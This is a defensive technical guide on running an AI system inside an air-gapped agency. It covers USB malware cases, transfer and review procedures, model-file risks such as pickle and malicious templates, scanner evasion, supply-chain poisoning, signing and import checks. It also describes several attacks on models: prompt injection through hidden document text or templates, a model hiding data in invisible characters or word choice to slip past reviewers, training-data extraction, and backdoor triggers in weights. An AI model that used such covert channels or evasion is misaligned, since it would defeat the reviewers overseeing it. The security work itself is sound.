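Even if no cable or radio joins the two sides, someone still has to carry in the example agency's quarterly delivery on a drive. The drive can also carry malware in and stolen documents out.

### How a drive becomes a two-way link

The attack usually starts on the connected side. An attacker infects an office computer, for instance through an email attachment, and the malware copies itself onto the next USB drive that someone plugs in. It often looks like a file that the owner expects to find there. When the owner opens that file on an isolated computer, the malware runs and copies documents and passwords into a hidden folder on the drive. Once the drive is back in the office computer, the malware there sends the hidden files to the attacker over the internet and puts new instructions on the drive for the next trip.

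This link is slow, but it can carry a lot of data. The agency's 5 GB of document text would fit in the free space on almost any modern drive. If the drive crosses once a quarter, the attacker can send new instructions only four times a year. If staff also use it to carry reports out every week, that rises to about 50 times a year.

Some malware exploits a flaw in the operating system and starts as soon as the drive's contents appear on the screen, while other malware needs a person to click on it. A USB drive can also attack without any malicious file, because it contains a small processor running a program that identifies the device to the computer. In 2014 the security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that an attacker can rewrite this program so that the drive poses as a keyboard and types commands. Antivirus software checks the files on a drive but not this program.

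### Attacks that crossed on drives

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, the US deputy secretary of defense, described the case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. The malware, known as agent.btz, spread through both classified and unclassified networks and could have passed data to servers under foreign control. Lynn did not say how much it took, if anything. The Pentagon banned USB drives in November 2008 and relaxed the ban in 2010, but its rules for secret networks are still strict. According to STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a third-party copy of a US defense checklist, sites must disable removable-media drives on devices on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, unless the responsible local official approves their use.

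The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, could do its damage without sending any data out. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB drive, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The security company Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, about 60 percent of them in Iran. A rule that drives never leave the isolated side would not have stopped the sabotage, because the worm already carried the attackers' instructions when it arrived.

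A 2021 survey by the security company ESET found 17 sets of malware tools from the previous 15 years that were built for air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives and targeted Windows, SecurityWeek reported, and four had emerged in 2020. In *Jumping the air gap*, a presentation of ESET's research, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022) counted only malware that gives an attacker a hidden, offline way to communicate with an isolated system. They separated "connected" tools, which relay data through an infected computer on the internet, from "offline" ones, which have no such relay and so need someone near the target to prepare or collect the drives.

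The survey covers only attacks that researchers found, and a government that discovers malware on a secret network may never tell a security company. The finding about Windows is still useful to the agency. AI servers usually run Linux, so the known tools would not have worked on them, but they could have infected the users' computers if those run Windows. Malware there can read everything the user can retrieve from the corpus. ESET warned that air gapping is "not a silver bullet" against attackers who exploit outdated systems or careless employees. It recommended up-to-date security software, which it sells, but isolated computers are often behind on updates.

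The attacks have continued since the survey. In 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had used USB drives against air-gapped government systems in Europe. The group stole sensitive information at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Nobody has established who the group works for.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and named Ruby Jumper. Park attributed it with high confidence to APT37, a hacking group backed by North Korea. One of the campaign's tools uses a removable drive to relay commands and stolen files, which it keeps in a folder that resembles the Windows recycle bin. Each command carries an identifier for one computer, so several infected machines can share a drive. A second tool hides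 the owner's real files and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which start the malware when clicked.

Park named no victims and did not estimate how many computers the campaign infected. The file meant to infect the next computer was also empty when the malware first installed it, and Park concluded that the attackers probably fill it in later. The report is good evidence of how the tools work but not of how far they spread. It also suggests a simple defence, which is for staff to copy only the documents they expect and check that each one is a document, so that the shortcuts and the hidden folder are left behind.

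### How often people connect unsafe drives

In a study published in 2016, researchers at the University of Illinois left 297 USB drives around the campus to measure how people treat drives they find. The drives held files that contacted the researchers' server when someone opened them. People opened files on 45 percent of the drives, and the first drive was in a computer within six minutes. The researchers could not detect drives that people connected without opening a file, but 98 percent of the drives disappeared from where they had been left, so the share that people connected is between 45 and 98 percent.

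Most people who found a drive and answered a survey said they had wanted to return it to its owner. Staff in a secure building should be more careful than people on an open campus, but training that warns only against curiosity would not address this motive. Employees also need somewhere to hand in drives they find.

Figures for workplaces come mainly from vendors. Honeywell, which sells USB scanners to industrial plants, reported in 2024 that 51 percent of the malware its product had detected was designed to use USB devices, up from 9 percent in 2019. Because this is a share of the malware detected, it does not show how likely a drive is to be infected.

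The agency can keep its own count, but it will learn slowly. If it scans 20 drives in a year and finds no malware, the true infection rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Any malware the scanners miss would add to that.

### Bringing files in

Two US documents cover most of what the agency needs. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) is a two-page guide for industrial plants. DCSA's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) gives detailed rules for the contractors it oversees that hold classified information.

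Contractors now have to follow a newer guide, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*. At a March 2026 meeting, an industry representative said that DCSA's regional offices should enforce it as a guide, not as new requirements (Information Security Oversight Office, *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The 2020 manual is still a useful model for organisations that DCSA does not oversee.

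Applied to the agency, the procedure could work like this:

1. A trained transfer agent, appointed in writing, copies the files to a drive that the agency owns and scans it on the connected side.
2. The agent takes the drive to the transfer station, which is not connected to either network.
3. At the station, the agent copies only the expected files, scans them with a product from another maker and converts documents to simple formats.
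4. The agent writes the results to a blank write-once disc, or to a new drive with a write-protect switch if they are too large.
5. On the isolated side, one designated computer reads the disc. The agent checks the hash of each file against a printed list from the station.
6. The agent records the transfer in a log.
7. The disc or drive stays on the isolated side until staff destroy it.

DCSA tells contractors to keep the number of transfer agents to a minimum. A site still needs two, because if the only agent is on holiday when an urgent file arrives, someone without training will probably carry it in.

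NIST recommends that organisations buy their own media, lock it away and label each item with who may use it, where and for what. It treats every other drive as untrusted. If a supplier sends files on its own drive, the agent should copy them at the transfer station and take the drive no further. A labelled drive can still be unsafe, since it may recently have been plugged into an infected computer.

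The transfer station keeps outside drives away from isolated computers, but stolen files can still leave through it. Suppose staff carry one drive between the office and the station, and another between the station and the isolated side. Malware on the station could copy stolen files from the second drive to the first. Using a new disc for each delivery to the isolated side prevents this, because nothing comes back.

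The station is also the computer most exposed to harmful files. Its scanner has to open each file to check it, so a flaw in the scanner can give an attacker control of the station. After each delivery, staff should erase the station and reinstall it from a clean copy.

DCSA requires files to be scanned twice, once on the source computer and again before they go onto the destination system, using products from different vendors if possible. If each scanner missed 10 percent of malware and their misses were unrelated, only 1 percent would get past both. In practice the misses overlap, because vendors share samples and new malware is unknown to all of them. A third scanner would catch less additional malware than the second did.

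Conversion removes some of what scanners miss. Saving a word-processing file as plain text removes any macros, which are small programs that run inside the document. The station can also turn each page into a picture and use text recognition to read the words back. That would have removed the white-on-white paragraph from the pump manual, since it would not show up in the picture. Text recognition sometimes misreads figures, so staff should check safety limits against the original. Conversion also leaves visible false claims in place, and it cannot be used on weights or program files, which need other checks.

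None of this helps if someone can plug a drive into another computer. NIST suggests disabling unnecessary ports in the computer's settings or blocking them physically with locks or glue. The agency cannot block every port on its 200 desktop computers because the keyboards need some of them. It can configure the computers to accept only approved devices, but a malicious drive may imitate an approved keyboard. If someone reads them, alerts for newly connected devices may catch that.

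A DCSA log entry includes who requested the transfer, who carried it out, each file's name, format, classification, source and destination, and the number of copies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require full verification of transfer logs at least monthly for systems holding secret or top-secret data. An agency employee who is not a transfer agent should compare the log with the computers' records of connected devices and seek an explanation for any drive that appears in those records but not in the log.

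Neither US document bans all returns of drives. NIST allows a drive to be reused on different equipment after reformatting. DCSA requires a test that the drive's write protection works, and if the protection fails, the drive takes on the higher classification of the system it was in. A ban on returns is simpler for the agency and would use up only a few drives a year. Ordinary reformatting often leaves old data behind and does not change the program in the drive's own processor.

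### USB drives, write-once discs and data diodes

| | USB drive | Write-once disc | Inbound data diode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to several terabytes | 700 MB for a CD, up to 128 GB for the largest Blu-ray discs | No fixed limit |
| Typical speed | About 100 MB to over 1 GB per second | Up to about 70 MB per second | About 125 MB to over 1 GB per second |
| Reverse flow | Possible unless write protection works | None once the disc is closed | None through the diode |
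| Attack surface | Files, file system and the drive's own processor | Files and file system | Files and the receiving software, which is always exposed |

Discs are the safest of these for small deliveries. A disc has no processor that can act as a keyboard, and a computer cannot add anything to a disc once the burning software has closed it. That protection depends on keeping blank discs away from the isolated side, because anyone with a burner and a blank disc could copy data onto it and carry it out.

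Limited capacity is the main drawback of optical discs. The agency's 140 GB model would need six ordinary 25 GB Blu-ray discs, and staff would have to split the file and rejoin it. The compressed 35 GB version fits on one 50 GB disc. For the full model, a new USB drive that staff never bring back out of the isolated network is a reasonable exception.

A diode suits an organisation that imports files every day, but it removes the person who might notice a problem. An attacker who controls the sending computer can also try one file after another against the receiving software, at any hour. The filters in front of a diode therefore have to do everything the transfer station and the agent would otherwise do.

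Organisations that import data often also use cross-domain systems, which connect networks of different classification levels and check what passes between them. In *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, Mohseni (2025) called manually burning CDs "cumbersome" and presented such a system as a faster way for military software developers to move their work. DISA, the US defence agency that runs the service, was promoting its own product, but the complaint is plausible.

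However, a cross-domain system is a permanent connection, so the network behind it no longer has an air gap. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015) requires a department-level decision on the risk before anyone uses such a system. With four deliveries a year, the agency saves too little time to justify the connection.

### Reviewing what goes out

Staff also need to take some files off the isolated side, such as reports for release and logs for a supplier's engineers. Under DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), anything written to media on a classified system must be handled as if it were as sensitive as the most secret data on that system. This applies even if the file contains nothing sensitive, until a transfer agent has completed the outbound procedure.

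DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* requires two authorised people to be physically present throughout an outbound transfer, so a manager's approval from another room is not enough. The same rules do not require a second person for inbound transfers. A harmful import may be reversible, but nobody can reliably recall a secret once it has left.

The DCSA manual allows five file formats: plain text, web pages and three kinds of image. Reviewers must examine every file, and they generally convert it to one of these formats first. They review drawings and presentations in the original program before converting them, because saving these files as images merges their layers and reviewers can then no longer remove secret material. They look for pictures covered by other pictures, charts that contain the entire spreadsheet they were made from, comments, tracked changes, footnotes and speaker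 notes. After the review, they copy the converted file to factory-fresh media and confirm that nothing else was copied with it.

New media matter because of leftover data. A computer stores files in fixed-size blocks and rarely fills the last one. According to an older US rule, *trusted download*, the unused space can contain random fragments of classified data from the computer's memory. With 4,096-byte blocks, a 1,000-byte note leaves 3,096 bytes that a reviewer reading the note would never see.

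Automatic checks can help with the reading. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires keyword checks on all text that staff manually export from secret and top-secret systems. Anything that fails a security check goes into quarantine until someone decides whether to release it.

A language model's answers are harder to review than ordinary documents. The model may describe a secret project without using any word on the keyword list. It may also combine facts from ten documents into one paragraph, and the combination can be secret even if each fact is harmless. DCSA tells reviewers to consider this risk, but only a reviewer who knows the subject well can judge it. The reviewer should therefore see the passages the model used as well as its answer.

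Text can also contain invisible characters, and an instruction hidden in a document could make the model encode data in them. Saving the answer in ASCII, the basic character set that the DCSA manual allows, removes those characters. It does not remove a message hidden in the choice of words, such as the project code that a reviewer mistakes for a part number. An employee would remove most such messages by rewriting the summary, which takes only a few minutes for a short text.

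Logs are too large to review in full. The agency's users ask 4,000 questions a day, so at one minute for each question and its answer, a reviewer would need almost 67 hours to read one day's log. When the serving software fails, staff should copy out only the technical error messages from around that time, after removing names, file paths and prompts.

Crash reports are more dangerous because some include a copy of the computer's memory. On an AI server, this can contain users' questions, retrieved passages, passwords and parts of the model. Staff should turn off memory copies in reports meant for suppliers and never send an existing copy. They can try to reproduce the fault on a connected spare computer with invented documents and send the supplier that computer's report instead. This fails if the fault occurs only with the real documents. A short error message can leave on paper, since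 DCSA does not treat printing and expert review as an electronic transfer. The page must still carry the right classification marking.

Sometimes a supplier needs data before its product will work. According to the Information Security Oversight Office minutes, the industry representative asked for guidance on software licences and firmware updates that normally need an internet connection for validation. Contractors without a connection have to move data out of the classified system. Before buying any product, the agency should ask what data the product needs to send out, and choose one with a licence file that works offline.

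If secret data reaches a connected computer, deleting the file is not enough, because copies may remain in backups or on the disk. In the US system, the government owner of the data decides whether technical cleaning is enough or the contractor must destroy the drive. The agency should settle that question in its incident plan.

### Why trained weights should stay inside

Suppose the agency trains an adapter on its own reports, and a partner organisation asks for a copy. The adapter is a file containing only numbers. During training, each report slightly changes millions of them, and other reports change the same ones. No part of the file corresponds to a particular document, so a reviewer cannot find the secret passages and delete them.

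Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that a trained model can still reproduce such passages. They recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names and phone numbers. Some had appeared in only one document in the training data, so a model can remember text it has not seen many times. GPT-2 learned from public web pages, though, and how much an adapter memorises depends on its size and on how often training repeats each document.

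A small file is not necessarily safe either. A 200 MB adapter is tiny next to a 140 GB model, but 200 MB of plain text would fill more than 66,000 pages of 3,000 characters. Training stores text far less efficiently than a plain text file does, but the agency cannot determine how much text the adapter holds, and a single page may be enough to cause harm.

The partner might suggest testing the adapter by asking it for secrets. Finding one would rule out releasing the adapter, but finding none would not show that it is safe to release, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT rarely repeated its training data in normal use, so a tester who asked only ordinary questions would have judged it safe. When they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it began to reproduce training data, and they extracted more than 10,000 passages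 with about $200 of queries.

Differentially private training offers a stronger guarantee by limiting how much any one document can influence the weights and adding random noise to hide the influence that remains. The usual guarantee covers each document separately, so a project name that occurs in 400 reports may still be recoverable. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate. This method can reduce the damage if an adapter leaks, but it does not permit the agency to release secret training data.

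The DCSA manual's rules for unreadable files also suit model weights, which it does not mention. Reviewers must assume that any file that is neither text nor graphics is classified, because its sensitivity "cannot generally be determined without intensive technical analysis". No known analysis could determine the sensitivity of weights. The agency should therefore give trained weights the same classification as the most sensitive document used in training, and keep them on the isolated side. The same applies to compressed copies and copies merged with another model.

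The index of the retrieval corpus should stay inside too, because its lists of numbers can reveal the text they were made from. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues were often able to reconstruct short texts exactly from such lists.

Under the manual, contractors may not move a finished program to a less secret system, but they can review its source code as text, move that, and rebuild the program there. Instead of sharing its adapter, the agency could similarly select training examples it is willing to release, review them as text, and let the partner use them to train a new adapter on a clean copy of the public model. The new adapter may be weaker, because the most useful examples may be the secret ones.

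## Importing model files and the software that runs them

The transfer station can convert a document to plain text, but a model's weights must arrive with every number intact, along with the software that runs them. The model files and the software can both contain code that runs as soon as staff load or install them.

### Why loading a model can run code

Many model files use pickle, a format built into Python, the language of most AI software. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild whatever the developer saved. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three types. An import instruction fetches a function by name, an invoke instruction runs it with values from the file, and an alter instruction changes an existing object.

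A harmless file uses these instructions to create a table and fill it with weights. A malicious file can instead call the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it a command that copies or deletes files. The command runs with the permissions of the account that loaded the model. If that account belongs to an administrator, the attacker may gain control of the whole server.

A repository, the online folder in which a developer publishes a model, can also contain ordinary Python files. New model designs often need them because existing software lacks the instructions for combining the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, explain that these files run with the user's full rights if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. They examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. This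 number shows how often users must decide whether to turn the setting on, but it doesn't measure attacks, because most of the code is probably there to make the models work.

An attacker can use even a file that holds only data to exploit the program that reads it. A model file usually begins with a header that gives the number and size of the items that follow. If the program uses a false size without checking it, it may reserve too little memory and overwrite other data in memory with the rest of the file. An attacker can sometimes use this to run code. In 2024 the data company Databricks reported several flaws of this kind in the library that reads GGUF, a popular format for running models on local computers.

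### Pickle, safetensors, GGUF and ONNX

| Format | What it stores | What it can execute | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, including the weights | Any Python function on the computer | Full control of the account that loads it |
| safetensors | Weights and a short header with their names, types and shapes | Nothing | Flaws in the reading software, and the separate files that come with the weights |
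| GGUF | Weights, settings, tokenizer and usually a prompt template, all in one file | Only the template, which the serving software runs | Flaws in the reading software, and a harmful template or tokenizer |
| ONNX | Weights and the sequence of calculations that uses them | The operations that the software supports, plus any custom ones staff install | Flaws in the reading software, custom operations and links to other files |

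Safetensors is the best choice for the example agency. In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the format's software and found no flaw that would let a file run code. But a safetensors file holds only weights, so the settings, tokenizer and prompt template come in separate files and need their own checks.

A prompt template is a small program, with conditions and loops, that arranges the system's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents in the order the model expects. In 2024 researchers found that a popular Python package for running GGUF models executed templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could take over the computer. The package's developers fixed this, but a template can still do harm without taking over the computer. For example, it could add the sentence "recommend the cheapest repair" to the prompt whenever a question contains the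 word "pump". The user would not see the added sentence, and a test of the weights would not detect it. Most templates are short enough for an employee to read in full.

A tokenizer file matches pieces of text to the numbers a model uses, and it may have more than 100,000 entries, too many to check by reading. If someone swapped the entries for "safe" and "unsafe", the user would see the wrong word even when the model output the right number. Staff should compare the file's hash with that of the developer's original.

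A single ONNX file is limited to 2 GB, so a 140 GB model keeps its weights in separate files and the main file lists their locations. Older versions of the ONNX software accepted locations outside the model's folder, so a malicious model could make the software read other files on the computer.

Models also come in formats other than these four. In a talk at an open-source security conference, Guo (2026) described a study of 41 formats on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. The agency can refuse all but one or two formats.

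Refusing pickle files should exclude few popular models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent). Some of those repositories came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so even a well-known developer's model may come in an unsafe format.

### Malicious files in public repositories

In May 2026 a fake repository became the top trending entry on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the page of a real OpenAI model and told users to run a loading script. The script fetched commands from the internet. On Windows, those commands installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

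The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Download and like counts are therefore poor evidence that a repository is genuine.

The harmful code was in the script, so a scan of the weights would not have found it. Storing the weights in a safe format does not make the other files in the folder safe. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical script, and five had "GGUF" in their names.

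If an agency employee had run this script on a connected Windows computer, the attackers could have stolen the password for downloading updates. The script could not have fetched its commands on the isolated side. Malware in a pickle file can work there if the file already contains everything it needs. The security company ReversingLabs has also found malware in pickle files on Hugging Face.

It is hard to say how common malicious models are. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models, or 1 in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or 1 in 900. The two searches used different detectors, and either may have missed malicious files.

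### How well scanners work

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files without running them. Most scanners check each function that a file imports against a list of dangerous or permitted functions.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes 22 routes by which five common AI libraries can end up reading pickle data, many of which involve archives or compressed files. The researchers built test files for each route and tried them on four such scanners. Each file contained a well-known dangerous command, so any scanner that found the pickle data should have recognised the command. All four scanners completely missed 19 of the 22 routes.

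A second test used ordinary pickle files and 133 less familiar functions that an attacker could misuse. The best scanner missed 89 percent of the functions, and the others missed nearly all. Liu and colleagues also found nine kinds of file that can make a scanner stop with an error, and seven of these got past all four scanners.

Liu and colleagues designed these files to escape detection, so the results do not show how much ordinary malware the scanners catch. Some vendors have since improved their products, but when Qin and colleagues tested the latest versions of three scanners in 2026, none could read any of seven example files from Liu's work.

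Qin and colleagues compared the three with their own scanner, DITTO, on 1,051 model files, of which 92 were malicious.

| Scanner | Files it could read | False alarms among harmless files it read | Misses among malicious files it read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The miss rates in the last column leave out files that a scanner could not read, which makes some scanners look better than they are. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe, and its 8.4 percent miss rate implies that it read only 83 of the 92 malicious files. The nine unread files would also have raised no alarm, bringing the total to 16. Staff should treat an unreadable file as they would a detected threat.

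False alarms are a problem too. If 1 in 1,000 files is malicious, a scanner with PickleScan's error rate raises about 287 false alarms for each real threat, and staff are likely to stop taking alarms seriously. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the popular repositories and found them harmless.

DITTO follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps have a legitimate purpose. It missed none of 92 malicious files, which is promising, but its developers also built the test. Even on similar files, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With a smaller language model, GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the model into judging the file harmless. The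 researchers tried this once and failed, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

*SafePickle* (2026) describes a scanner that learns from examples instead of using a list of functions. It correctly classified all nine evasive files in one test. On a broader set, its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 81 percent, compared with 76 percent for an earlier method.

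Another defence is a restricted loader, which refuses to run any function that is not on a short list of permitted ones. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has used one by default since version 2.6. Qin and colleagues write that nobody has found a way to combine PyTorch's permitted functions into an attack. Pradhan and colleagues report an attack that gets past the loader, and an evasion rate of 63 percent across the scanners they tested. Both claims about the loader can be true because they concern different kinds of attack. PyTorch's maintainers also disclosed in 2025 that a flaw in older versions let a file run code despite the restriction.

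Some programs turn the restriction off. In a preprint of *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that NVIDIA's NeMo software does so because its models would not load otherwise. NVIDIA fixed one of the unsafe routes the researchers found in NeMo, but put off a decision on another for a year because it could not close that route "without rendering the application unusable".

Scanners and restricted loaders are useful as extra checks, but neither is reliable enough to justify importing a pickle file from an unknown developer.

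### Packages, containers and drivers

A language-model server may depend on more than 100 Python packages. Staff choose a few, and an installation program selects the rest. Large organisations often keep a mirror, a local copy of a public package collection, and carry its contents to the isolated side so administrators can install whatever they need.

In March 2026 attackers published two poisoned releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to different language models. Both collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, blocked both releases within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers suspected that the attackers had got in through a compromised security scanner called Trivy, which suggests that scanners need checking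 before import too.

A mirror could have carried LiteLLM's poisoned code across an air gap as follows:

1. The mirror copies new releases from PyPI every night, and one copy runs while the poisoned release is available.
2. PyPI blocks the release a few hours later, but the mirror keeps its copy.
3. Weeks later, staff copy the mirror to a drive. Its hashes match, because the mirror has faithfully copied the poisoned files.
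4. An administrator on the isolated side installs the newest version in the mirror, and the malicious code runs.

Malware in an imported file could not send passwords out of the isolated network, but it would have the rights of the account that started Python. It could do more damage when staff rehearse the installation on a computer with internet access, which they need to do to find missing files, because it could steal any passwords stored on that computer. The rehearsal computer should therefore hold no passwords that work elsewhere.

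Automatic copying increases the risk. If a poisoned release is available for three hours, a mirror that copies once a day at a random time has a 1-in-8 chance of copying it, compared with about 1 in 730 for a single download at a random time in the quarter. The agency should instead download only the packages on a fixed list, with an exact version and hash for each, and wait two weeks before accepting a new release. The wait would have kept out both LiteLLM releases, but it delays security fixes, so staff need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones. It does not help against malware that stays undiscovered for more than two weeks.

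Siddiq and colleagues warn that an attacker can also change files in a mirror or in a computer's cache of earlier downloads while the original stays clean. Staff should compare file hashes with the developer's own list, not the mirror's.

Containers make importing easier, but they can include malicious or outdated packages. A container's label, such as "latest", can later point to a different file, so staff should identify each container by its hash. Staff also should not rely on a container to confine malicious code. In July 2025 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to graphics processors. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of the whole server.

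Drivers run with high privileges, so staff should download them only from the chip maker and check the maker's signature. The driver, operating system and serving software must also be compatible, so staff should test and import them as a set.

Serving software can still use pickle after the model has been converted to safetensors. In 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several popular model servers used pickle for messages between their parts, so anyone who could reach the right network port could run code on the server. The agency should keep those ports closed to the 200 users' computers.

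*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats adapters and tokenizers as part of the same supply chain as weights and packages. A 200 MB adapter can use pickle just as a full model can, so it needs the full import procedure.

### What a signature proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published its Model Signing specification in 2025. A signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the file names and hashes. The developer signs the list with a private key, and the program saves the list and signature in a separate file. To verify the model, staff compute the hashes again, compare them with the list, and check the signature with the developer's public key.

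One signature can therefore cover the weights, the tokenizer, the template and any custom code. If someone changes a single bit in any of them, verification fails. Staff should also reject files that are in the folder but not on the signed list, since the signature does not cover them.

Developers can sign with their own key, with a certificate from their organisation, or through Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an online account and records it in a public log. Staff on the isolated side can verify a signature offline if it was made with a developer's own key. To verify Sigstore signatures, they first have to bring in the service's public keys, and then keep them up to date.

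A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved exactly these bytes, but not who the holder is. The makers of the fake OpenAI repository could have signed their files with their own key, and verification with that key would have succeeded. Staff should obtain the developer's key through a separate route, such as the developer's official website or a contract.

A signature also doesn't prove that a model is safe or current. The signature is still valid if an attacker got into the developer's systems before signing, or if training left a backdoor in the weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that signature and hash checks alone accepted six of nine attacks on document updates, and that further checks for problems such as outdated versions and revoked keys stopped those six.

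Many developers publish hashes without a signature. A hash detects a damaged download, but if it is on the same web page as the file, someone who takes over the developer's account can change both.

### What to record in an inventory

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every part of the system with its version, source and hash. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and their training data. The agency's inventory should cover the weights, adapters, tokenizer, template, packages, containers and drivers.

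The inventory is most useful after the import. When a developer announces a flaw, staff can search a copy on the connected side and learn within minutes whether the isolated system is affected. They can keep a copy there because they make the inventory before any agency documents are involved. The copy would still help an attacker choose a flaw to exploit, so few people should have access to it.

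Automatic inventory tools can miss a component that a developer has copied into another package under a different name. The inventory also cannot show that a listed component is safe. LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have appeared as an ordinary package until someone discovered that it contained malware.

### The import step by step

The agency's 140 GB model usually arrives as about 30 weight files and several small ones. The computer that downloads them should be used for nothing else.

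1. Choose a version and pin it. Staff record the developer's account, the repository and the code that identifies its exact state. They choose safetensors if the developer offers it. A warning sign is an account name that differs from the developer's by one letter, or a repository that appeared only a few days ago.

2. Download the files on the connected side without running any scripts. The step has failed if a weight file is missing or the folder contains a program that the developer's documentation does not mention.

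3. Check the hashes and the signature. At 500 MB per second, hashing the model takes

   140,000 MB ÷ 500 MB per second = 280 seconds,

   or 4 minutes and 40 seconds. A single different hash is a failure. The usual cause is a damaged download, so staff download that file again. If the second copy has the same wrong hash, the file on the website may have changed, and they should stop and ask the developer.

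4. Convert the model if it is not in an approved format. Converting a pickle file means opening it, so staff scan it first and use a restricted loader on an offline computer that they erase afterwards. They then compare the weights in the two versions. Missing or different numbers are a failure, and so is a refusal by the loader. Staff should not turn off the restriction to make the conversion work. The developer's signature does not cover the converted file, so the agency signs a new list of hashes with its own key.

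5. Scan all the files, including packages and containers. An alarm, an error or an unread file counts as a failure. Some antivirus programs skip files above a certain size and still report that they found no threats, so staff should check the log to see which files the scanner actually read.

6. Load the model on a quarantined machine with no network and no agency documents. A computer with 256 GB of ordinary memory can run it without graphics processors, though slowly. Staff record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they try to contact. If loading the weights opens a command window or changes a system file, the model has failed. A quiet test is weaker evidence, because malware may wait or hide. The program in the fake OpenAI repository looked for signs of a virtual machine, so staff should use a physical computer.

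7. Record the inventory. Staff compare it with what is installed on the quarantined machine. A package that is on the machine but not in the inventory is a failure, as is a component whose source nobody can name.

8. Have two people approve the import. The second person hashes the files independently and checks the developer's key on a different computer. If both approvals are a minute apart, the second person cannot have done this, because the hashing alone takes almost five minutes.

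9. Carry the model across on a new drive, by way of the transfer station. Staff also carry a printed copy of one hash, computed from the complete list of hashes. It is only 64 characters long, so a person can compare it by eye. A broken seal, an unexplained gap in the transfer log or a drive with the wrong serial number means that the model should not go in.

10. Hash everything again on the isolated side. This takes another 280 seconds at 500 MB per second, but 23 minutes and 20 seconds if the drive can be read at only 100 MB per second. If a hash differs, the drive may be faulty or someone may have changed the file on the way. Staff should keep the drive for investigation and start again from the approved copy.

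11. Register the model. The entry gives its name, version, hashes, inventory and approvers. The serving software should check the register each time it starts and refuse any model that is not in it. A running model with no entry means that someone has bypassed the procedure or changed the files since.

The 35 GB compressed version needs its own import. Volunteers often publish the compressed versions of open-weight models, and the developer's hashes and signature do not cover those files. The agency can avoid relying on a volunteer's file by importing the full model and compressing it on the quarantined machine. It then signs the compressed file and records which original it came from.

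## Testing imported weights for hidden behaviour

A model can pass every file check and still contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the agency's model might assess pumps correctly unless a question or retrieved document mentions a particular supplier, in which case it reports that the pump is safe even if it isn't.

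File checks miss a backdoor because it consists of ordinary weights rather than malicious code, a distinction drawn in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A safe file format stores those weights unchanged, and the hashes and signature will be valid if the attacker planted the backdoor before the developer signed the files.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

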